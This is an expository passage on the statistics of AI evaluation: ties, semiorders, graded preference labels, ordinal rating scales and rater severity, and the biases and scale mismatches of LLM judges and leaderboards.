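| o3 | 0.818 | 0.324 |
| Average of all 22 | 0.901 | 0.480 |

With Gemma 3 27B as the anchor, 5 of the 231 pairs of models came out in a different order from the full comparison, and with o3 as the anchor, 21 did. Compared with the human ranking, about a third of the pairs were reversed with o3 as the anchor and about a fifth with Qwen3 32B.

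The worst anchor, o3, was also the strongest model in the set. It beat all the others on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when every model loses to the anchor, the results can't show which of them lost by less. Similarly, when every model beats a weak anchor, the results can't show which won by more. The Bradley-Terry formula has the same property, since the information one comparison gives about the gap between two models is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the probability that one of them wins. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.0475 when one side wins 95 per cent of the time, so the lopsided comparison gives about a fifth as much information.

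Don-Yehiya and colleagues also worked out how many prompts a benchmark would need. If one model does better than another on 55 per cent of the prompts that separate them, detecting this edge reliably takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the anchor, only 45 per cent of prompts separated a typical pair, so the benchmark would need 1,372 prompts, nearly twice as many as it has. Even with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor, only 61 per cent of prompts separated pairs.

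Much of this damage would occur even with a perfectly consistent judge, so the differences between anchors don't measure how often judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. They do show that a win rate against one opponent is a poor substitute for a place on a common scale. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend using a model of middling performance as the anchor if a leaderboard can't avoid having one.

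### The right order on the wrong scale

Leaderboard points measure how consistently voters prefer one model to another, so replacing human voters with an LLM judge can change the scores even when the order stays nearly the same. Kargi and Salinas had eight LLM judges decide about 25,000 battles each among 55 models from Arena, then compared the resulting scores with those from human votes. The judges' rankings were close to the human leaderboard, with rank correlations from 0.868 to 0.976, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their scores differed from the human scores by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. For comparison, only 34 points separated the first model from the fifteenth on Arena's November leaderboard.

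The judges' scores were too high for strong models and too low for weak ones. Kargi and Salinas think the most likely reason is that the fit treats narrow and decisive wins alike. Their judges marked each response from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and a win by 9 to 8 counted as much as a win by 8 to 2. A judge that repeatedly favors the same model by a narrow margin therefore produces a long run of wins, which the Bradley-Terry formula turns into a large gap in scores. Human voters waver or disagree over close calls, so their votes on the same responses produce a smaller gap.

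When Kargi and Salinas converted the margin between the marks into a probability of winning and fitted the scores to those probabilities, the average error fell to 17.9 points. The responses hadn't changed, so the improvement came entirely from a better estimate of how consistently people would choose.

Changing the judge can also change a leaderboard's order. Kargi and Salinas found that Gemini 2.5's win rate on Arena-Hard was 79.0 per cent with one judge and 49.1 per cent with another, which moved it from second place to eighth. The stated margins of error were 2 and 2.5 points.

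### Removing a handful of votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes could be removed to change which model ranks first. Because testing every possible set of votes would take far too long, they estimated how much each vote pushes the top two scores apart, removed the most influential votes, and refitted the scores to check that the order had changed. Their figures are therefore upper bounds, since removing a smaller set might also change the order.

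| Data | Who judged | Votes removed | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | Visitors | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM judge | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

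The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were both defeats for GPT-4-1106-preview, an early version of GPT-4, against models in 43rd and 45th place. Removing them moved it into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Such upsets have a large effect because the scores are fitted so that each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. A loss to an equally rated model leaves a model half a win below its predicted total, while a loss to one it should beat 95 per cent of the time leaves it 0.95 of a win below.

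A result that depends on two votes mostly shows that two models were practically tied. Huang and colleagues found that a ranking is more fragile when the scores are closer. In the same check on 109,892 professional basketball games, removing only 17 games changed the top team. Readers who treated the two GPT-4 scores as equal would not have been misled. It is more worrying that some leaderboards had a single leader even after allowing for bootstrapped confidence intervals, but lost that clear leader when a small share of the votes was removed.

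MT-bench's ranking was the most robust. Its 80 questions were written to distinguish between models and its human judges are experts, whereas visitors to the arenas ask whatever they like. It also included only six models, so the top ones may simply have been further apart.

Huang and colleagues suggest that leaderboards should ask voters how confident they are and give confident votes more weight. This might reduce the effect of upsets caused by careless votes. It wouldn't move B from 0.5 to 0.9, though, because a reader can be completely confident that a misspelt answer is slightly worse than a clean one.

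## Answers of more, less or indifferent

A reader who has to choose between two responses casts the same vote whether the choice was easy or close. If she can also answer "indifferent", a single judgement can record that the two are close. But this answer is harder to interpret than a preference, because people give it for different reasons.

### What "indifferent" can mean

Suppose a reader compares two answers to the painkiller question and clicks "no difference". She may think they are equally good, or one may be better by too little for her to notice. She may be unable to compare them because one is clearer, the other warns about alcohol, and she doesn't know how to weigh clarity against a warning. Or she may not want to answer, because both texts are long and the button lets her move on.

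When a rater calls two responses a tie, we should give them the same utility only if she values them equally. If the difference is too small for her to notice, their utilities are close but may not be equal. If she can't compare them, her preference relation isn't connected, so no utility function can represent it. If she didn't want to answer, we have learned nothing about the responses. A tie also doesn't show whether either response is good, so some sites offer a "both are bad" vote as well.

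The small-improvement test can distinguish equal value from incomparability. Suppose we correct a spelling mistake in the clearer answer, and she prefers the corrected version to the original. If the original was exactly as good as the answer with the warning, the corrected version must be better than that answer. If she still can't choose between them, the original and the answer with the warning weren't equal in value. In Savage's example, adding a bell to the bicycle didn't settle the child's choice between the bicycle and the pony, so those weren't equal in value either.

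This doesn't prove that the options are incomparable, since she may lack information. If the two answers recommend different doses and she doesn't know which is safe, correcting the spelling won't help her choose, but looking up the dose will. The test also can't identify people who don't want to answer. To identify them, a researcher can include a few pairs in which one response is obviously better, or provide a separate "skip" button.

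### Semiorders

Differences too small to notice cause a problem for the usual theory, which assumes that indifference is transitive. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, developed an alternative. He imagined someone who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. Suppose we prepare 401 cups, starting with one cube and adding a hundredth of a cube each time. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, she would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but she prefers the first.

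In a semiorder, a person prefers one option to another only if its utility is higher by more than a threshold, t:

she prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + t.

Suppose someone likes her coffee sweet, the utility of a cup is its sugar in grams, and her threshold for preferring one cup to another is a difference of 5 grams. She is indifferent between 10 and 14 grams, and between 14 and 18, because each gap is only 4 grams. But she prefers 18 to 10, because that gap is 8.

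Two conditions on her answers, besides never preferring an option to itself, make them a semiorder:

- If she prefers w to x and y to z, then she prefers w to z or y to x (or both).
- If she prefers x to y and y to z, then for any other option w, she prefers x to w or w to z (or both).

Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that a utility function with a constant threshold can represent any semiorder on a finite set of options. Strict preferences in a semiorder must still be transitive, so a semiorder can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

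The three-way answers can reveal an order even among options she calls indifferent. She prefers 18 grams to 10 but not to 14, so 14 must rank above 10. The answers also give some information about differences, because two cups are further apart when she prefers one of them than when she is indifferent. But they don't give an interval scale. With the same threshold, we could renumber 10, 14 and 18 as 10, 11 and 16 without changing any of her answers, even though the two smaller gaps, which were equal, would then differ by a factor of five.

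Semiorders also show why the small-improvement test can mislead. Suppose we improve the 10-gram cup to 16 grams. She prefers it to the original but is still indifferent between it and the 14-gram cup, even though all the cups are comparable. After a second noticeable improvement, to 22 grams, she prefers it to the 14-gram cup. Options she is indifferent between are at most one threshold apart, and two noticeable improvements add more than two thresholds, so she must prefer the improved option. If she still can't choose after two such improvements, a constant threshold can't explain why.

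### The just-noticeable step as a unit

If enough cups are available, we can count the noticeable steps between two of them. The first cup she prefers to one with 10 grams has just over 15, and the next steps come at just over 20, 25 and 30. Four steps fit between 10 and 32 grams, but not five, so that gap is more than four thresholds and at most five. Two steps fit between 32 and 43 grams, so that gap is between two and three thresholds. Going by the counts, the first gap is twice the second, but it could be anywhere from 1.33 to 2.5 times as large. The relative uncertainty shrinks over longer distances.

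This method needs plenty of options in between. If we have only the three painkiller responses, and the reader prefers A to B and B to C, we know only that A is more than two thresholds above C, and the gap could be three thresholds or three hundred.

Edgeworth suggested in 1881 that just-noticeable differences could provide a common unit for different people's utilities. If we divide each reader's utilities by the smallest difference she can notice, the arbitrary unit of her scale no longer matters, because multiplying her numbers by 3 triples that difference too. If one reader prefers A to B by two noticeable steps and another prefers B to A by five, the total favours B by three steps.

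Yew-Kwang Ng returned to the idea in a 1975 article on what he called finite sensibility. In *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (2018), Argenziano and Gilboa argue that data on consumers' choices are enough to compare people in this way. Many economists think such comparisons need other evidence.

Equal steps in utility need not correspond to equal physical amounts. Weber's law in perception is that the smallest increase a person notices is a fixed proportion of the starting amount. Argenziano and Gilboa point out elsewhere that the just-noticeable step is then constant on a logarithmic scale. If someone notices a 10 per cent increase in sugar, it takes about seven steps to go from 10 grams to 20, and about seven more to go from 20 to 40.

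The main objection to counting noticeable steps is that people who notice more differences don't necessarily care more about them. A copy editor may see twenty levels of quality between two answers where another reader sees two. Counting steps would give the editor ten times as much influence, even if both care equally about which answer they get. Someone who could detect any improvement, however small, would have unlimited influence.

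The size of the step also depends on how we measure it. People's judgements vary, so we have to decide how often they must notice a difference for it to count as a step, perhaps 75 per cent of the time. A tired reader has larger steps than a rested one, and software that highlights every changed word makes the steps smaller. It would be strange if a reader's preferences counted for more because she had better software.

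Argenziano and Gilboa are right that choices can reveal thresholds, but no choice can show that one person's step is worth as much as another's. Treating the steps as equal in worth is an ethical assumption, and the editor gives us a good reason to reject it.

### Comparing everything with one baseline

Often a developer only wants to know whether a new model is better than the current one. If a reader compares each new response with a baseline, the responses fall into three classes: better, worse and indifferent. This is enough to accept or reject them, but it doesn't rank the responses within a class. Even within the indifferent class, the reader can prefer one response to another. For example, with 14 grams of sugar as the baseline, the cups with 10 and 18 grams are both in the indifferent class, although the coffee drinker prefers 18 to 10.

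The net win rate summarises these verdicts over many prompts:

net win rate = (wins − losses) / all comparisons.

Suppose a new model gives a better response than the old one on 55 of 100 prompts, a worse one on 20 and an equally good one on 25. Its net win rate, wins minus losses, is 35 per cent. A second model that wins 35, ties 65 and loses none has the same rate. But if the first model's wins are corrected spellings and some of its losses are responses that recommend dangerous doses, the second model is the safer choice. The net win rate gives every prompt equal weight, however much the difference between the responses matters. Publishing the numbers of wins, ties and losses would at least show that the first model sometimes gives worse responses than the old one.

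If each tie counts as half a win, a model's share of wins is always 50 per cent plus half its net win rate, so the two measures give the same information. Both models here have a share of 67.5 per cent.

### Two ways to count a tie in one benchmark

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 freelance projects in fields including animation, architecture and data analysis. Evaluators compare an agent's work with that of the professional who did the original project. They choose one of three verdicts: the agent's work is worse and a reasonable client would reject it, it is as good and the client would accept it, or it is better.

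The main measure is the automation rate, the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's, so a tie counts as a full success. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 per cent.

Evaluators also compare agents with each other. Mazeika and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model to turn all the comparisons into scores, with the professionals fixed at 1,000 points and a tie counting as half a win for each side. Suppose one agent matches the professional on every project, while another does better on half and worse on the other half. If we used only these comparisons, both would score 1,000, but the first would have an automation rate of 100 per cent and the second 50 per cent.

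Both rules make sense for their purposes. A client who would accept either piece of work doesn't need the agent to win, so a tie counts as a success. When the aim is to predict which of two agents people will prefer, a tie can reasonably count as evidence for neither.

However, the same score can mean that the evaluators were indifferent or that they disagreed. Mazeika and colleagues record a 50/50 preference if most of the evaluators of a pair are indifferent, but also if one prefers the first agent's work, one prefers the second's and one is indifferent.

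When comparing two agents, two evaluators gave the same verdict 56.9 per cent of the time and preferred different agents 5.9 per cent of the time. In the remaining 37 per cent or so, one evaluator had a preference and the other was indifferent. Evaluators with different thresholds for reporting a preference would produce this pattern, since they could agree about which work was better but disagree about whether the difference was worth reporting.

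### Statistical models of ties

How we treat ties can greatly change the distances on a scale. Suppose 100 readers compare response A with the misspelt response B, and 38 prefer A, 2 prefer B and 60 say there is no real difference.

If we discard the ties, A wins by 38 to 2, or odds of 19 to 1. If we count each tie as half a win, A wins by 68 to 32, or odds of about 2 to 1.

Rao and Kupper published another method in 1967, which adds a threshold to the Bradley-Terry model. Let d be A's score minus B's, and let η be the threshold. Then

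P(A wins) = 1/(1 + e^(η − d)) and P(B wins) = 1/(1 + e^(η + d)),

and the rest of the probability goes to a tie. This is a semiorder with random variation added. A reader prefers A only if it seems better by more than η at that moment. If η is zero, there are no ties, and we have the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

Davidson's model of 1970 instead treats a tie as a third outcome with its own weight. The chances that A wins, that they tie and that B wins are in the proportions

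e^θA : ν e^((θA + θB)/2) : e^θB,

where θA and θB are the scores and ν controls how common ties are. Ties are most likely between equally good options. The odds of a win against a loss are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model, however many ties there are.

Fitting each method to these 100 votes alone gives the following distances between A and B.

| Treatment of ties | Difference in score | In chess points |
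|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 2.94 | 512 |
| Half a win each | 0.75 | 131 |
| Rao and Kupper | 1.70 | 296 |
| Davidson | 2.94 | 512 |

Suppose B still beats the dangerous response C by 95 votes to 5, with no ties. On a scale where C is 0 and A is 1, discarding the ties between A and B puts B at 0.5, as forced choices did. Counting them as half wins puts B at 0.80, much closer to the 0.9 from the reader's standard gamble. Allowing "indifferent" as an answer can therefore add some of the information about importance that forced choices leave out.

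But this works only if readers choose a tie to mean that the difference hardly matters. If they choose it because they don't want to read both answers, counting ties as half wins still shrinks the estimated distance, even though the tie isn't evidence that the answers are close. None of these methods distinguishes between the two kinds of tie. The methods agree more on rankings than on distances. If every pair is compared equally often, Davidson's model ranks options in the same order as counting wins plus half the ties.

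In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prefer to count a tie as half a win for each response when training reward models. They argue that Rao and Kupper's model adds a number that developers have to tune, and that a reward model doesn't need to predict how often people will call a tie. In their method, a tie pulls the scores of the two responses together.

They tested this with 32,768 training pairs, varying the share that were ties. The table shows how often two reward models, based on small Llama and Gemma language models, picked the better response on RewardBench, a separate test.

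| Share of ties in training | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

A moderate share of ties did little harm, but the gains were small and uneven. With nothing but ties, a model can fit the data by giving every response the same score, so it learns nothing useful. The ties in this experiment came from another reward model, so they aren't evidence of what people mean when they choose a tie.

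### Judges that keep changing their verdict

A judge that can declare a tie won't necessarily do so when two responses are close. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, both compare each of 29 pairs of good responses 50 times. The judges' own marks for the responses were nearly equal, averaging 9.3 out of 10 for one set and 9.4 for the other.

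On average, 13.6 per cent of the verdicts on a pair differed from the judge's most common verdict on it. For each judge, this share was above 20 per cent for eight pairs and about 5 per cent or less for half of all pairs. The average fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini when the judges ran at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes their choice of words least random.

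Yagubyan blames forced choice, which he says amplifies differences that don't exist. But the prompts let the judges answer "tie", so they weren't forced to choose. "Tie" wasn't GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict on any pair, and it was GPT-4.1-mini's on only three. On one of those three, "tie" accounted for just 44 per cent of the answers, so allowing ties didn't make the judge's verdicts stable on that pair.

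Similar marks also don't show that two responses are equally good. A reader might give both A and the misspelt B a 9 and still prefer A every time she sees them together. A consistent preference may reveal a small difference that the marks are too coarse to record. A pair looks most like a tie when a judge keeps reversing her preference between the two responses.

Yagubyan recommends asking repeatedly and taking the majority verdict. On average, 11 judgements were enough to match the majority of all 50 with 95 per cent probability. This makes the verdict more stable but hides how close the pair was. Suppose a judge picks one response 60 per cent of the time. A majority of 11 votes will favour that response about 75 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 votes about 98 per cent of the time. Recording the 60 per cent would show that the pair was close.

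### Slightly better and much better

Some datasets record how strongly readers prefer one response to another. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two collections of human judgements for training reward models, use seven levels from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). The labels are ordinal, so they don't specify how far apart the levels are.

Developers have often chosen the sizes of the preferences themselves. For Llama 2, Meta tried requiring larger score differences for stronger preferences, with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" and "negligibly better". Another method gives stronger preferences two or three times the weight in training. Both methods assume a spacing between the answers that the readers never reported.

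Liu and colleagues propose giving the labels a numerical meaning before people use them. For example, the instructions could define "slightly better" to mean that 75 per cent of the population would prefer the first response. In their experiment with simulated labels, the Llama model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 76.7 per cent with two levels of preference to 81.0 per cent with five. But they generated the labels so that the average label for each pair matched the assumed share of people who preferred the first response. The gain shows that graded labels can help if people follow the instructions, but the experiment did not test whether people would follow them.

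These instructions also make the labels measure agreement between people instead of strength of preference. Nearly everyone would prefer A to the misspelt B, so a reader who follows the instructions should give A the strongest label, even though she thinks it is only slightly better.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, use the data to estimate the boundaries between the labels, which they call thresholds. Statisticians also call them cut-points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the boundaries are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. The reader answers "about equal" if her impression of the difference in reward falls between −0.5 and 0.5, "slightly better" if it falls between 0.5 and 1.5, "better" between 1.5 and 3, and "significantly better" above 3.

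Her impression varies around the true difference in reward, s, so the same pair can get different labels. For any boundary ζ, the probability of a label below it is

1/(1 + e^(s − ζ)).

If s is 2, the chance of a label below the boundary at 3 is 73 per cent, and the chance of one below the boundary at 1.5 is 38 per cent. The chance of "better" is the difference, about 35 per cent. The same method gives 27 per cent for "significantly better", 20 per cent for "slightly better" and 11 per cent for "about equal", which leaves 8 per cent for labels that favour the other response. With just one boundary on each side of zero, the model is Rao and Kupper's model of ties.

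Training adjusts the rewards and boundaries together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. If the model places every pair between the right boundaries, scaling up all the rewards and boundaries always improves the fit. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty that stops the boundaries from growing without limit.

They trained three language models on each of the two HelpSteer datasets and scored each trained model on two tests, for 12 comparisons. Their best version, which places the boundaries symmetrically around zero, beat all three methods with hand-picked numbers in 7 of the 12. The advantage is modest, but the best hand-picked method varied from case to case, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which to use.

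The advantage was clearer in predicting how strong a preference was. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, their method predicted the exact label 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one level 72.5 per cent of the time. They also fitted boundaries to reward models already trained with hand-picked numbers. The best of these was exactly right 16.1 per cent of the time and within one level 48.7 per cent of the time. Even the better method usually missed the exact label, so the difference between two rewards is only a rough guide to how strongly a reader prefers one response over another.

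The middle label has the same ambiguity as a tie, because it covers pairs that a reader finds about equal as well as pairs she is unsure about. The method also uses one set of boundaries for everyone. Shifting the training labels by one level barely changed the RewardBench scores, because the boundaries could move with the labels. But if one reader says "better" where another would say "slightly better", the method will treat the first reader's preference as stronger, even if the two preferences are equally strong.

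## Ratings and scores given directly

A rater who scores a single response out of ten also has to draw boundaries between labels. She gives the response a 7 if her impression of its quality falls between her 6–7 boundary and her 7–8 boundary. The instructions rarely specify these boundaries, which may be unevenly spaced and may differ from another rater's.

Suppose two readers have the same impressions of the painkiller responses. On a scale from 0 to 100, A is at 96, the misspelt B is at 88 and the dangerous C is at 3. The first reader gives a 10 to anything above 95, an 8 to anything between 80 and 90, and a 1 to anything below 20, so her marks are 10, 8 and 1. The second reader never gives a 10, gives a 9 to anything above 85, and dislikes giving less than 3, so his marks are 9, 9 and 3. They agree about the responses, but her marks average 6.3 and his average 7. In her marks, the gap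 between C and B is also only 3.5 times the gap between B and A, although in her impression it was more than ten times as large.

LLM judges also use scales differently. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that one judge may use all five points on a scale while another effectively uses only three. A 3 would then be a middling score from the first judge but could be the lowest score the second ever gives.

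### The dispute over averaging

Stevens thought that averaging ordinal scores was strictly improper but often useful. The psychometrician Frederic Lord defended the practice in 1953 with a comic story about a professor who sells football shirt numbers from a machine. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low. The professor believes it is wrong to average such numbers because they only serve as names. A statistician averages them anyway and finds that a random draw from the machine would hardly ever produce such a low mean. He argues that the calculation works the same way whatever the numbers stand for.

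The statistician is right because his question, whether the machine assigned the numbers at random, is about the numbers themselves. Similarly, if a rater's average mark drops from 8 to 6 overnight, something has changed, whatever kind of scale she uses. But people usually average marks to learn which of two models gives better responses, and that question is about the impressions behind the marks.

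In 2018 the psychologists Torrin Liddell and John Kruschke showed that treating ordinal marks as evenly spaced can produce false effects, hide real ones and even reverse the order of two groups, as *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (Syiem and Velloso, 2026) reports. To see how a reversal can happen, suppose raters mark responses from 1 to 5, with boundaries at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. Their impressions of a steady model's responses follow a bell curve with an average of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. For an uneven model, the average is 4.5 and the standard deviation is 2. The uneven model makes the better impression on average, but its marks average 3.97 against the steady model's 4.19, because its best responses can get no more than a 5 while its bad ones pull the average down.

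We could instead estimate the impressions from the marks and compare their averages. In 2019 the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argued that this comparison is also inconclusive. They were writing about surveys that ask people whether they are very happy, pretty happy or not too happy, and they applied the argument about relabelling an order to the impressions. If we replace each impression q with −e^(−q), the order of the responses stays the same, but differences between bad responses grow. The averages become −0.017 for the steady model and −0.082 for the uneven one, so the steady model's average is again higher. When impressions follow bell curves, some relabelling of this kind can always reverse the order of the averages unless the two spreads are exactly equal. Bond and Lang used such relabellings to reverse prominent findings in nine areas of happiness research.

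Some economists replied that researchers should compare medians, because no relabelling of the scale changes which median is higher. The uneven model has the higher median here, 4.5 against 4.2. Others, including Caspar Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik, replied that many reversals require people to use the scale in an implausibly uneven way. That defence is reasonable for a question about happiness but weaker for medical advice, where the difference between a poor answer and a dangerous one may be far larger than that between a good answer and an excellent one. Comparing medians doesn't help there either, because the median doesn't reflect how bad the worst answers are.

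Researchers still often compare means of ordinal data, despite the arguments against it. According to Syiem and Velloso, most writers on the subject agree that marks on a single question shouldn't be treated as evenly spaced, but disagree about totals of several questions. In 94 papers from a leading 2024 conference on human-computer interaction, Syiem and Velloso found 71 analyses of variance and 84 t-tests on ordinal data, both of which compare means. They found only ten uses of the models they recommend, which estimate the boundaries between marks.

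### Estimating thresholds and severity

The boundary models for "slightly better" and "much better" also work for marks on single responses. A family of them named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch adds a term for each rater's severity. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, propose this version for language models:

ln(odds of mark k against mark k − 1) = θ − δ − α − τk,

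where θ is the ability of the model that wrote the response, δ is the difficulty of the prompt, α is the severity of the rater and τk is the threshold for mark k. The thresholds need not be evenly spaced.

Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater each score the same 400 responses from one model to one prompt, on a scale from 1 to 4.

| Mark | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 16 |
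| 2 | 150 | 96 |
| 3 | 175 | 224 |
| 4 | 25 | 64 |
| Average | 2.44 | 2.84 |

The strict rater's odds of giving a 2 instead of a 1 are 150 to 50, or 3. Her odds are 1.17 for a 3 instead of a 2, and 0.14 for a 4 instead of a 3. The lenient rater's odds are 6, 2.33 and 0.29, twice as high at every step. The model and the prompt are the same, so the difference must come from severity, which means the strict rater's α is higher by ln 2, or 0.69.

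The thresholds can be calculated from the same odds, because only τ changes from step to step within one rater's column. The logarithms of the strict rater's odds are 1.10, 0.15 and −1.95, so the second threshold is 0.94 above the first and the third is 2.10 above the second. Moving the raters from mostly 3s to mostly 4s therefore takes a much bigger improvement than one would expect from a one-point difference in marks.

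Now the strict rater alone marks a second model's responses to the prompt, and they average 2.68. The strict rater's odds are 4.5, 1.75 and 0.21, which are 1.5 times the odds for the first model. The second model's ability is therefore higher by ln 1.5, or 0.41, even though its average is below the 2.84 that the lenient rater gave the first model. The formula predicts that the lenient rater would have given the second model an average of 3.05.

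This correction depends on the 400 responses that both raters marked. If each rater had marked only one model's responses, we couldn't have told a strict rater from a weak model. The formula also assumes that a strict rater is equally strict at every step, which isn't true of a rater who marks normally but never gives a 4. Its distances, like Bradley-Terry scores, measure how consistently raters choose, not how much a difference matters.

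Katoch and colleagues fitted a model of this kind, with added terms for several known biases, to the marks and comparisons GPT-4 gave as the judge for MT-bench. GPT-4 favoured language models from its own provider by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies their odds of winning by about 1.5. Correcting for all the biases reversed the order of about a tenth of the pairs of language models. More judgements from GPT-4 would have made the estimate of the biased ranking more precise but would not have removed the bias.

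In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used the formula to compare LLM raters with people. They used social media comments that 11,143 people had rated on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. On the scale estimated from the human answers, all nine LLMs they tested called comments hateful more readily than the median person did. They also estimated a separate scale from the LLMs' answers alone. The comments fell in nearly the same order on both scales, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but on the LLM scale the questions about violence, genocide and dehumanising language were much further from the milder ones than on the human scale.

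On those three questions, the LLMs' thresholds were out of order. If the threshold for "strongly agree" is below the one for "agree", then "agree" is never the most likely answer, however hateful the comment is. The LLMs still agreed well with one another on most questions, with a score of 0.758 on the question about violence, where 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can agree closely without using the marks as an ordered scale. These results concern hate speech, and LLMs may use other scales better.

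### How the choice of scale changes the marks

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the choice of scale affects judges' ratings, especially for open-ended tasks such as judging conversations and summaries. This suggests that judges don't simply convert a fixed opinion to the scale they are given. Twelve graduate students and six LLMs rated 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The LLMs' average ratings were closest to the students' on the 0 to 5 scale and furthest from them on the 0 to 10 scale. The best scale varied with the task, but each of the six tasks had only 25 items.

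Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, instead found a slight advantage for finer scales. Ten newer models rated the sentiment or toxicity of about 500 sentences each. After conversion to a scale from 1 to 7, the models' ratings differed from the average human rating of a sentence by 0.44 points when the models used scales of 0 to 1 or 0 to 100, and by 0.55 when they used 1 to 7 or −3 to 3.

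The two results are compatible because the experiments allowed different answers. Li and colleagues let everyone use fractions on every scale, so they tested only the effect of the range. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges gave whole numbers on the coarser scales, but the human ratings were averages over 10 or 15 people, which can be fractions such as 4.3. A judge that can answer only 4 or 5 will miss a target of 4.3 even if its assessment is accurate.

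Across all their designs, Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were off by only 0.11 points on average. But changing only the scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points, so two researchers who use different scales can get different averages for the same sentences. The scale from −3 to 3 made judges overrate toxicity by 0.31 points, probably because they took 0 to mean "neutral" rather than "halfway to the most toxic".

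### A perfect ranking with the wrong acceptance rate

Employers and economists want to know how often AI does a job well enough to use, which requires accurate scores as well as an accurate ranking. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, tested whether LLM judges can provide both. They used a survey with 45,796 ratings of AI responses to workplace tasks, from people in the United States who said they had experience in the relevant occupation. On its nine-point scale, a 1 means the response needs complete rework, a 7 means it is just good enough to use without edits, and a 9 means it is of superior quality. Responses rated 7 or higher count as acceptable.

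Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations, combining models from six families with different prompts and formats, on 4,501 ratings set aside for testing. To measure ordering, they took pairs of responses to the same task that had received different marks from workers, and counted how often the judge ordered them as the workers' marks did, with a tie as half a success. All 33 configurations did better than the 50 per cent expected by chance, and 25 reached at least 60 per cent. The share of acceptable responses was 61.1 per cent according to the workers, but the configurations' estimates ranged from 3.0 to 97.9 per cent.

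| Judge | Pairs in the workers' order | Average mark, compared with workers | Share acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.5% | 3.23 lower | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 0.12 higher | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.7% | 0.91 higher | 97.9% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, one response at a time | 59.6% | 1.21 higher | About 90% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, responses together, with examples | 65.8% | 0.65 lower | 51.0% |
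| Statistical model that sees only the response's words | 64.3% | 0.05 lower | 43.5% |

The judge with the highest estimate gave nearly every response an 8, so it barely ranked them. But Claude Opus 4.7 and the fine-tuned Qwen model in the fourth row ordered the responses about equally well, even though their average marks were more than 4 points apart. The ordering scores also call for caution, because the simple statistical model in the last row, trained on workers' ratings without an LLM, came within 1.5 percentage points of the best judge.

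Lyu and Thompson illustrate the problem with a paralegal who scores five case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, and a judge who scores them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge ranks the summaries in the same order as the paralegal, but the paralegal finds three acceptable and the judge finds none. Within any task, we can replace each score x with ax + b, where a is positive, and choose b to move the average wherever we like without changing the ranking. If we choose a different b for each task, we can also change which task has the higher average. A nine-point scale restricts these changes but doesn't prevent them. A ranking could determine the acceptance rate only if it also included a reference point, such as a summary that was just good enough to use.

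Correcting a judge's average mark can still leave its acceptance rate wrong. GPT-OSS-120B's average mark was almost the same as the workers', but its marks were bunched close to 7, the mark needed for acceptance, and its acceptance rate was 17 percentage points too high. Lyu and Thompson also replaced each judge's marks with the average mark that workers gave to the same judge-marked group of responses. This removed nearly all the bias in the averages, but the typical judge's acceptance rate was still wrong by 10.7 points. For example, suppose workers give an average of 6.8 to the responses that a judge marks 5. After conversion, all of these responses get 6.8 and are rejected, even though workers may have accepted half of them.

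It works much better to estimate, for each mark, the chance that workers would accept the response. This cut the overall error to at most 0.1 points. But the method requires enough of the workers' ratings to show that they accept about 61 per cent of responses, and a constant estimate did about as well without any judge. To be worth using, a judge must also distinguish the responses workers accept from those they reject. Even after correction, the best judge explained only 8.5 per cent of the variation in individual ratings.

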